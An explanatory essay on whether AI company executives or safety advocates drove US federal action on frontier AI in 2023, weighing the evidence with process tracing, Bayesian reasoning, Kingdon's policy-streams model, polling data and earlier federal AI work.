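# Company executives and safety advocates as causes of US federal action on frontier AI in 2023

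## What did Washington do about frontier AI in 2023?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and any that would surpass them. In 2023 the US federal government began to treat these models as a policy problem of their own. Senators questioned the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, about how to regulate his industry. President Joe Biden's staff obtained safety promises from seven AI companies in July and from eight more in September. On 30 October Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers of the largest models had to tell the government how they trained, tested and protected them. Congress passed no law on frontier AI that year.

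Before officials turned to frontier AI in 2023, federal policy addressed AI in general. The White House proposed a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and early in 2023 Biden ordered agencies to root out bias in the AI they use. He recalled both steps in remarks collected in the White House's *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). Executives of the leading AI companies and safety advocates may both have helped turn federal policy towards the frontier. It is hard to say how much each group contributed, partly because some people belonged to both.

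### The models and the people

The clearest official definition of the frontier dates from July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the companies' promises, every promise about particular models applies only to models more powerful overall than any already released. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of the existing standard. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the wording excluded GPT-4 itself, anything weaker, and apparently narrow-purpose systems.

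The executives who matter most led the firms building frontier models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (with its DeepMind unit) and Microsoft. Four of them met Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials at the White House on 4 May. The White House readout (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and notes that Biden dropped by. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was absent. An administration official told CNN that the meeting focused on companies then leading the field, especially in consumer products, according to Fortune (2023). By July the White House had expanded the group to include Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection.

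Safety advocates were people and organisations outside the AI companies who pressed for action on severe risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping people build weapons or escaping human control. Two non-profits were prominent in 2023. The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called for a halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

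Civil rights, labour and consumer groups also pressed the White House, but mostly about harms AI was already causing. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) described significant pressure from labour and civil rights organisations, and quoted a former official on law enforcement's use of facial recognition. These groups also had access to Biden, who met a group in San Francisco in June that included Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, both known as critics of large technology companies.

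Several people had ties to both the AI companies and the safety advocates. Elon Musk signed the pause letter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). In September he attended a Senate forum as the head of a new AI company, xAI, and called for a federal department of AI, according to ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the extinction statement while running companies whose work it concerned. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists them among the notable signatories and adds that leaders from Meta did not sign. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, testified beside Altman as an independent scientist, though he had founded AI companies. Many of the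 dangers he described, such as false accusations and bad medical advice from chatbots, came from products already in use.

### The order of events

The sequence begins with ChatGPT. By the May meeting it had over 100 million monthly users, making it the fastest-growing consumer application in history, according to The Sociable's *Tech CEOs called to White House to discuss AI risks*.

| Date | Event | Who acted |
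|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Company |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Advocates |
| 4 May | Harris meets the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | White House |
| 16 May | Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Senate |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement | Advocates, with executives among the signatories |
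| 20 June | Biden meets AI researchers and critics of the industry in San Francisco | White House |
| June | Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer announces his goals for AI legislation | Senate |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | White House and companies |
| 7–8 September | Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley present a framework for an AI law | Senate |
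| 12 September | Eight more companies join the commitments | White House and companies |
| 13 September | Schumer holds the first Senate AI Insight Forum | Senate |
| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | White House |

White House officials worked on the executive order for months before it was issued, and were drafting its binding duties while they were still collecting voluntary commitments from companies. CNN reported on 20 June that they were laying the groundwork for several actions, including executive orders, and Politico reported the same day that the chief of staff's office was meeting several times a week on AI. The fact sheet of 21 July, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that an order was in development.

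### What each instrument could do

The events in the table differ in legal force. At a congressional hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public and sometimes under oath, and publishes the record. A hearing creates no duties for companies, though it can lead to a bill. Blumenthal opened the 16 May hearing by calling it the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He then swore in Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Altman suggested, among other things, that the government consider licensing for models above a certain level of capability, which would mean that developers needed its permission to build or release them.

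Schumer argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" would not suffice for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*), so he invited senators to closed Insight Forums with executives, researchers, unions and civil rights groups instead. He wanted bipartisan legislation within a year (Fortune, 2023). He held nine forums (Wikipedia, *A.I. Insight forums*), on subjects from copyright to existential risk (VentureBeat, *Senate begins private AI meetings*). More than 60 senators came to the first one, by Schumer's count. He told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when asked whether government should regulate AI, but The Hill reported that the attendees did not agree on how to do so or which agency should be in charge.

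A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no AI statute or regulation requires a company to make or keep. The seven companies made eight such promises in July. These included testing new models with internal and outside teams, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output), and developing ways to mark AI-generated images and sound. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. O'Brien and Miller (2023) noted in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight without settling who would audit them or hold them to account. Wang, Huang and colleagues later scored 16 companies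 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, but the average was 54%. A low score may reflect poor disclosure rather than a broken promise.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president needs authority for it from the Constitution or an existing statute, and a later president can revoke it without asking Congress. For the frontier AI provisions of Order 14110, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

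In an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until the Secretary chose other criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster, with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, also had to report it.

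A cluster of that size running at full capacity would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Covington advised clients in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the testing and reporting duties might not affect most AI systems, although the agencies had discretion to widen them. The duties did not amount to licensing, because a developer had to inform the government but did not need its permission to train or release a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with many of Biden's other orders (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

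A statute is an act of Congress, which normally means that both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it. Congress can use one to bind companies directly, create a new agency and set penalties, and a president cannot revoke it alone. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework was an outline for a statute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises it under five headings:

- licensing by an independent oversight body
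- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
- transparency
- protection of consumers and children

The bipartisan AI framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley would have required companies to register with an oversight body if they developed sophisticated models or models for use in high-risk situations, according to the law firm Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

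Congress passed no frontier AI statute in 2023. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster judged in *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* that legislators were still gathering information and were "not close to enacting a national AI law". At the end of October, Boak and O'Brien described Congress as still in the early stages of debate. AGORA's entry for the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), based on a copy collected in September 2024, lists the framework as neither enacted nor finalised.

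### Two accounts of the cause

One account gives the main role to the executives. They controlled the models and knew more about them than anyone in government, and four of them attended a White House meeting before most of the year's federal action. Altman raised licensing before a Senate subcommittee in May, and in September the subcommittee's leaders put licensing first in their framework. The July commitments depended on companies being willing to make them. Biden's order then built on those commitments, and both documents cover models that might copy themselves as well as the usual concerns about weapons and hacking. Critics can accept this account and still draw a darker conclusion from it. O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors worried that the kind of regulation under discussion would help rich companies that had moved first, because newcomers could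 not afford to comply.

On the rival account, the advocates played the main role, and the best evidence is the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute published it six weeks before the White House meeting and almost eight weeks before Altman testified. Besides the pause, which no government imposed, the letter called for new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, for watermarking, and for the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed an oversight body, the companies promised to work on watermarking, and Biden ordered reports on large models and large computing clusters. The reports on clusters are especially strong evidence for this account, because the companies had offered nothing similar in July. Even when the heads of three leading AI companies warned of extinction, they did so by signing a statement published by an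 advocacy organisation. On this view, the executives lent their prestige to a concern and to policies that people outside their companies had already put forward.

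## How can anyone tell who caused a policy?

The argument that executives caused the policy and the argument that advocates did both rest on a group asking for something and officials later doing something similar. The group may have persuaded the officials, but the officials may have already made up their minds, or ChatGPT's popularity may have prompted both to act. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher needs a definition of influence and a way to check for it without being able to rerun events.

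The effect of a cause is usually defined counterfactually, as the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If Biden would have signed the same order on the same day even if Altman had never testified, then the testimony had no counterfactual effect on the order, however often people quoted it.

The comparison is difficult because it involves a version of 2023 that never took place. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, an article on political science methods, notes that researchers who study a single event may compare it with hypothetical alternatives, using background knowledge to decide which are plausible. They also need to specify the alternative. "Without the extinction statement" could mean that the Center for AI Safety published nothing, or that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis gave the same warning in some other way. The statement's effect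 would probably be larger under the first reading.

Even a precise counterfactual can mislead when there are several causes. If two causes are each enough on their own, removing either one changes little. One group can also act through another, as when advocates persuade executives who then persuade officials.

### Four outcomes that can have different causes

"Federal action on frontier AI" covers at least four outcomes:

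- Attention: whether senior officials spent time on frontier AI as a problem of its own.
- Timing: when they acted.
- Content: what they asked of companies, such as red-team tests or reports on large computing clusters.
- Legal form: whether they used voluntary commitments, an executive order or a statute.

Policy scholars draw some of these distinctions. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates getting an idea onto the agenda from adoption, when officials choose it over competing ideas and formally make it policy. *The garbage can model*, a chapter on a theory of how organisations make decisions, distinguishes why an item reaches the agenda at a particular time from why it gets there at all. The theory is better at explaining when an agenda changes than how or why.

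The question "who caused the law?" has two good answers for California's 2018 privacy law, because its timing and its content had different causes. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a wealthy property developer funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators, fearing that voters would approve it, hurried through a statute to forestall it. They relied partly on language and guidance from lobbyists and industry insiders, which softened the requirements. The developer therefore drove the timing, while industry shaped the content. The threat of a ballot also helps explain why the law took the form of an ordinary statute.

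Similarly, in Washington, one group might have made the executive order come sooner while the other supplied its reporting rules, and possibly neither influenced Biden's decision to rely on the Defense Production Act.

### Process tracing

Process tracing tests a causal claim about a single case by checking for the evidence that each step of the claim predicts. Collier suggests starting with a timeline, then asking what evidence would confirm or undermine the causal ideas in it. He describes four kinds of test, adapted from the political scientist Andrew Bennett, who built on work by Stephen Van Evera. The tests differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it.

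A claim must pass a hoop test to stay under consideration, but passing does not prove it. Collier illustrates the tests with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. One suspect had a possible murder weapon, which keeps him under suspicion but does not prove his guilt. In politics, the most common hoop test is the order of events. The claim that Altman's testimony put licensing into the Blumenthal-Hawley framework passes this test, because he testified in May and the senators presented the framework in September. It would fail if a draft from April already contained the same licensing proposal.

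Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, comes close to proving a claim, while failing one weakens it only somewhat. In the story, someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put it there, so the plot must have begun with someone in that household. For the licensing claim, the equivalent would be an email sent on 17 May in which a Senate aide asked a colleague to add licensing because Altman had proposed it. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the claim, since aides rarely publish their emails.

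Much political evidence is weaker than either of these. Altman's presence at a White House meeting makes it slightly more plausible that he influenced policy, and his absence would have made it slightly less so. Collier calls this a straw-in-the-wind test. The strongest test, which he calls doubly decisive, confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others. A single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, although several tests together sometimes can. Holmes concludes that the horse killed its trainer after ruling out two other suspects, but he can do this only because his list of suspects is short, and nobody has a complete list of what might have led the White House to act in 2023.

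Different investigators can also treat the same clue as a different test. The suspect with the weapon is timid, and the killer struck a savage blow. An investigator who thinks a timid man could never strike such a blow will eliminate him, but one who thinks it merely unlikely will keep him on the list.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, allows for such differences of degree. It uses three numbers: the probability of the claim before considering the evidence (the prior), the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. The result is the probability of the claim given the evidence (the posterior).

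This illustrative example uses guesses as inputs. The claim is that the White House would not have started engaging the AI companies without the extinction statement. The evidence against it is that Harris met four of their chief executives on 4 May, 26 days before the Center for AI Safety published the statement.

Take a prior of 0.5, which favours neither side. If the claim is true, a meeting before publication would be surprising, so its likelihood is 0.1. It is not zero, because officials could have heard about the statement privately while the organisers were gathering signatures. If the claim is false, other pressures would probably have produced a meeting by then anyway, so the likelihood is 0.8. Then:

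posterior = (0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.11

The evidence is eight times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Someone who started at even odds would end at eight to one against the claim, but someone who started 90% sure of it would still end at about 53%.

Altman gave his Senate testimony 12 days after the meeting, so it too is unlikely to have started the engagement. The pause letter came out before the meeting, so it could have started the engagement, but so could any other event of early 2023. Comparing dates with the meeting also only helps explain how the engagement began. The testimony and the extinction statement both came before the July commitments and the October order, so either could still have affected the content, timing or legal form of those actions.

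Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would object that this example compares a claim with its negation. They argue that a researcher should compare it with specific rivals, because a claim can be false in endless ways. They imagine finding a suspect's glove at a crime scene. If the only other suspect is the glove owner's bitter ex-spouse, who might have planted it, the glove would be fairly likely to turn up even if its owner were innocent. It would be much less likely to turn up if the only other suspect were a stranger.

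The White House example works better if we assume that exactly one of three things is true: the engagement depended on the extinction statement alone, it depended on Altman's testimony alone, or it would have started without either. If each has a prior of one third, and the likelihoods of the early meeting are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, then the posteriors are also 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. But the third possibility includes both "the pause letter started it" and "the popularity of ChatGPT started it". The date of the meeting fits these two about equally well, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

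In a 2019 addendum, Collier draws on work by Sherry Zaks to point out that rival explanations need not exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman handle this by treating each combination of causes as a separate hypothesis. For 2023, the hypotheses would range from "predominantly the executives" through "both in roughly equal measure" to "predominantly the advocates". They admit that it is hard to distinguish precisely between "mostly" and "predominantly".

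Fairfield and Charman think Bayes' rule makes the named tests unnecessary, because evidence supports a claim by degrees rather than simply passing or failing it. But they warn that numerical probabilities in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett's (2022) review of their later book, repeats a colleague's argument that researchers had to make these judgements anyway, and Bayesian analysis makes them transparent. Transparency seems the right reason to use the method here, because a reader who rejects the figure of 0.11 can at least say which of the three inputs is wrong.

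### Kingdon's policy windows

Process tracing can test a claim, but a researcher first needs some idea of which claims to test. The political scientist John Kingdon offered one in his 1984 book on how issues reach the US federal agenda. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that he rejected the tidy sequence in which officials notice a problem, commission solutions and pick the best. He described three separate streams, which can run in any order:

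- Problems: officials can attend seriously to only a few issues, and a sudden event can shift their attention from one to another.
- Proposals: researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop solutions slowly, often before anyone in power is interested. They "soften" them along the way to make them workable, affordable and acceptable.
- Politics: officials need a motive and an opportunity to act, which may depend on an election, the national mood or pressure from organised groups.

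Major change becomes possible when all three come together in a short "window of opportunity". Most windows close before anyone can use them. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" are people who keep a favoured solution ready and attach it to a suitable problem when a window opens.

This account makes different predictions for the four outcomes. Attention and timing should depend heavily on events that neither the executives nor the advocates planned, and ChatGPT's sudden popularity is an obvious candidate. Content should come largely from proposals that people had worked out before the window opened, so the relevant documents should date from 2022 or earlier. Those proposals should also be milder than their first backers wanted by the time they become law or reach the president's desk. As for legal form, Cairney and Zahariadis note that a president may be good at raising issues but unable to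 get major change through Congress. That fits the result in 2023, which was voluntary commitments and an executive order but no statute.

The streams are not completely separate, though. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep paying attention to a problem only if they know a solution exists. Someone with a workable proposal could therefore help sustain attention to a problem as well as shape the content of the policy. Cairney and Zahariadis also describe participants rushing to attach themselves to major legislation whenever it looks likely. If so, some executives and advocates may have come to Washington in 2023 because the policy window was already open.

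Kingdon's account can fit almost any outcome, which is a weakness. A follower of Kingdon can explain why Congress passed no frontier AI law by saying that the streams failed to meet, but could also have explained the passage of a law by saying that they met. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report criticism that studies using the framework lack rigour and do not define or measure its concepts consistently. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, complains that most scholars apply it superficially. The framework is more useful for deciding where to look for evidence than for settling who was responsible.

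### Why advocacy is hard to evaluate

A campaign to change federal policy can't be tested with a controlled experiment the way a charity's job-training scheme can, according to *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011), by the political scientist Steven Teles and the former Senate aide Mark Schmitt. Their main example compares the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions. Advocates in both worked for a decade or more, with large coalitions and plenty of money. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck".

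Success is therefore weak evidence that a campaign made the difference. The two authors add that one organisation often benefits from another's work, and that no single organisation or initiative is ever responsible for a successful effort. They also want evaluators to judge results over the longest feasible period, because officials can reverse a policy after adopting it. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 less than 15 months after Biden signed it, so any credit for the order itself is for a short-lived policy.

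Teles and Schmitt recommend trained judgement instead of formal metrics. Their model is the foreign intelligence analyst, who combines incomplete official reports with conversations with insiders, trusts some insiders more than others, and learns even from what she knows to be lies. This fits badly with Fairfield and Charman's aim of letting scholars locate exactly where they disagree, because an outsider cannot check an analyst's intuitions about Washington. But the two approaches can work together if the analyst writes down how likely she thinks each piece of evidence would be under each explanation.

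### Which evidence deserves most weight

Some kinds of evidence distinguish between rival explanations much better than others. The table ranks five kinds relevant to the events of 2023, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts and emails | Who proposed a provision, to whom, and when | Most stay private, and people may release them selectively |
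| Officials' accounts | What decision-makers noticed and the reasons they give | Officials forget, flatter allies and defend their own records |
| Rosters of meetings and hearings | Who had access, and when | Officials may listen to people without being persuaded |
| Matching text | That two documents may have a common origin | Both authors may have borrowed from someone else |
| Claims of interested parties | What a group wanted, and leads to follow up | The group gains from exaggerating its role |

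Even a written acknowledgement from officials can mislead. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping control of the policy. The White House did not have to document comments in this way for an executive order, but its officials had their own reasons to thank the people they had consulted.

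Research on influence often uses both lists of participants and evidence of shared language. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings in the "Oversight of AI" series, which began with Altman's appearance. The paper sorts participants by affiliation and codes short passages of the transcripts to find the dominant ways of talking about AI. This method can identify whose ideas were common at the hearings, but it cannot by itself establish whether senators learned those ideas from the witnesses or chose witnesses who already shared their views.

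A match between a group's wishes and a policy is similarly limited as evidence. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that such a match does not by itself prove regulatory capture, meaning policy bent towards the interests of the industry it is supposed to govern. They also report that large-scale computer comparisons of comments with final rules found weak associations at best. Matching text is stronger evidence when it is more unusual. Many people wanted safety testing in 2023, so a shared call for it is weak evidence of influence. An earlier proposal containing the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be much stronger evidence, and could be stronger than any roster, because two authors would be less likely to choose the same number independently.

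Researchers must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Three newspaper stories that rely on one unnamed official amount to one account. Researchers using Fairfield and Charman's method judge how likely each new piece of evidence is given the evidence already considered, so the second and third stories add almost nothing to the first.

Accounts from interested parties rank last because, as Teles and Schmitt put it, advocates have "profound incentives to overstate their own importance". Executives may have an incentive to understate theirs when critics accuse them of writing their own rules. Either side's claims deserve more weight when they go against its interests, as when a company lobbyist credits an advocacy group with a provision, or an advocate concedes that the White House had settled a question before she called.

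## What else was pushing Washington to act?

Perhaps neither company executives nor safety advocates were decisive. By early 2023 federal agencies already had several AI projects under way, and ChatGPT had given millions of Americans their first direct experience of a powerful language model. Those pressures may have been strong enough that officials would have acted even if Altman had never testified and nobody had published an open letter. Kingdon's theory of policy windows lends some support to this view.

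### Congress before and after ChatGPT

Members of Congress took an interest in AI well before ChatGPT. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a collection of statistics from Stanford University, ranks the Congress of 2019–20 as the most AI-focused in history up to then. In those two years, 173 pieces of legislation at least mentioned AI. Mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and research reports for Congress were more than three times as common as in the previous Congress.

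Congressional interest in AI grew again in 2023, with about 35% more federal AI bills than in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 181 bills for 2023 and 88 for 2022. The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), lists 134 for 2021. The best-known comparison, the more than doubling since 2022, exaggerates the change because 2022 was a low year. The comparison with 2021 is fairer because 2021 and 2023 were both the first year of a two-year Congress, when members usually introduce more bills.

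Mentions of AI in the proceedings of Congress rose more steeply, from 138 in 2022 to 240 in 2023, or about 74%. Across the 80 countries that Stanford HAI examined, mentions also rose about 74%, from 1,247 to 2,175. The similar increases suggest that legislators in many countries were responding to the same thing, most obviously ChatGPT. A hearing in Washington is a less likely cause of a worldwide rise, although the pause letter and the extinction statement made news abroad. In Britain, whose government hosted an AI safety summit that November, mentions nearly tripled, from 146 to 405. National politics could therefore push a country's increase far above the average, but the US increase matched the average.

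State legislators became more active too. Stanford HAI counted 150 state AI bills in 2023, up from 61 the year before, while *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a count of 191, an increase of 440%. Many state legislatures do most of their work early in the year, so legislators probably introduced a good number of these bills before Altman testified in May.

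These counts are a poor measure of interest in frontier AI because they include any bill that mentions AI. The federal bills in Stanford HAI's timeline for 2023 cover military cybersecurity, training for federal managers, jobs, computing resources for researchers, and deceptive election advertisements. Only one of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act, clearly addressed a severe risk safety advocates were warning about. Senators proposed it on 19 July, and its sponsors wanted health officials to assess whether AI could help someone develop a harmful biological agent.

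### Public opinion

Americans were already wary of AI when 2023 began. GovAI surveyed them in January and February, before the pause letter. YouGov (2023) ran a very large poll in April, soon after the letter. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) covered an Ipsos poll that ended the day before Altman testified. Pew Research Center (2023) repeated a question it had first asked in 2021.

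| Pollster and dates in 2023 | US adults | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, January–February | 4,000 | Does AI require "careful management"? | 91% agreed, against 83% in 2018 |
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 | Support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% in favour, 13% against |
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 | Concern that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
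| Reuters/Ipsos, 9–15 May | 4,415 | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% agreed, 22% disagreed |
| Pew Research Center, 31 July–6 August | 11,201 | Does more AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, against 38% in December 2022 |
| YouGov, 20 November | 1,989 | The same question about the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

Pew's surveys are the best evidence of when public opinion changed. The share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2023 it was 52%. The release alone therefore had little effect on opinion at first. ChatGPT's spread, the pause letter, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement all came between the last two surveys, so Pew's data cannot separate their effects.

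YouGov's question about human extinction is more useful here. Concern was no higher in November than in April, although between those months Altman testified, the Center for AI Safety published its statement, and Biden signed his order. The April figure may be a little high because, as YouGov explained, people had just answered a question about the proposed pause that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". Even so, neither the executives nor the advocates seem to have caused a lasting rise in public fear of extinction after April. If they influenced officials later in the year, they probably did it directly and not by alarming voters.

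A majority of poll respondents also supported strict regulation before either executives or safety advocates publicly asked for it that year. AI Impacts, a project that compiles surveys about AI, lists an early 2023 Monmouth University poll in which 55% of respondents favoured a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. That is close to licensing, which Altman proposed to the Senate months later. Respondents who had never thought about the subject may simply have found the comparison with drugs reassuring, but senators had little reason to think voters would punish them for supporting licensing.

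Public support was broad but probably not strong enough to force officials to act. In the Reuters poll, 82% of respondents were worried about a recession and 77% wanted more money for the police, so AI ranked below more familiar concerns. About 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, which made the issue politically safe for both parties. Polls by campaigners need more careful reading. The AI Policy Institute found 49% support for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, but AI Impacts points out that the institute is an advocacy group that favours caution.

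### What people worried about

ChatGPT could have made people worry about AI without making them worry about frontier AI in particular. A Swedish study allows a rough check, because Swedes got access to ChatGPT when Americans did but lived outside Washington's politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles about AI from 2000 to late October 2023. They found 318 that used the term and kept the 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided up the articles and judged whether each one's core argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all.

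The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023. Articles on short-term risk increased most, while those on long-term risk rose more modestly. Over the whole period, 31 articles concerned short-term risk and 11 long-term risk. Academics wrote most of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none of them.

The sample is small, and opinion articles differ from news. The American debate also reached Sweden. The researchers note that Max Tegmark, a Swedish physicist who initiated the pause letter, appears in the Swedish media. They cite a study by Xian and others of English-language news about generative AI, most of it American, which found that coverage rose sharply around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Still, if the Swedish pattern is typical, a government responding only to ChatGPT would have focused on bias, false information and jobs.

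In his opening statement on 16 May, Senator Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes as risks of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript. His "biggest nightmare" was that AI would put millions of people out of work. He did not mention AI escaping human control.

### Federal work already under way

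Washington already had many AI policy proposals by the time ChatGPT appeared. Stanford HAI tracked 55 American organisations, including think tanks, universities, industry groups and government agencies. In 2022 they published 284 papers with recommendations on AI policy, 3.2 times as many as in 2018. The most common main topic was industry and regulation.

In October 2022, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Under the first, developers would test systems before deployment. The Blueprint was not binding, and it covered systems that affect people's rights or access to services, such as those used in hiring or lending, whether or not the systems were advanced.

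The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered the framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of any AI system, in a law passed two years earlier. Biden later told NIST to write guidelines for safe AI under the executive order. His response therefore relied on an agency that was already working on AI risk, and on some of the methods it had developed under a policy that began before ChatGPT.

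Chip export controls are more relevant to frontier models. On 7 October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT's release, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers, which it defined partly by a threshold of theoretical computing capacity: 100 petaflops at double precision, or 10¹⁷ operations per second. A year later, Biden's order used the same kind of measure for the clusters that companies had to report to the department.

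Federal officials had been measuring computing clusters for national security reasons since before the pause letter, which weakens the argument that the advocates were behind the reports on clusters. But the export controls are only a partial precedent, because they restricted foreign buyers, while the order applied to American companies and set a threshold a thousand times higher. Someone still had to suggest using the same kind of measure on American developers.

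On 11 April 2023 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for public comments on how audits, assessments and certification could make AI systems trustworthy. Two days later Schumer announced that he had circulated an outline for AI legislation that would have independent experts test AI systems before release. In June he expanded the outline into the SAFE Innovation Framework. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes this and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework as notable and ambitious plans that Congress did not pass.

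Both initiatives started before the White House meeting in May, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement, so none of those could have prompted them. They came about three weeks after the pause letter, which could conceivably have played a part, but agencies rarely write a formal request for comments that quickly, and Schumer needed time to consult experts before he could circulate anything. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 on 14 March, eight days before the date of the letter. To credit the letter with getting Washington's attention, one would have to explain why the new model would not have done so by itself.

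### Regret over social media

Senators also wanted to avoid repeating the mistakes Congress had made with social media. Blumenthal told the May hearing that Congress had faced the same choice then and "failed to seize that moment". He blamed that failure for online predators and toxic content that exploits children, and said Congress now had to act on AI before the risks became real. He also counted Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post, among the mistakes.

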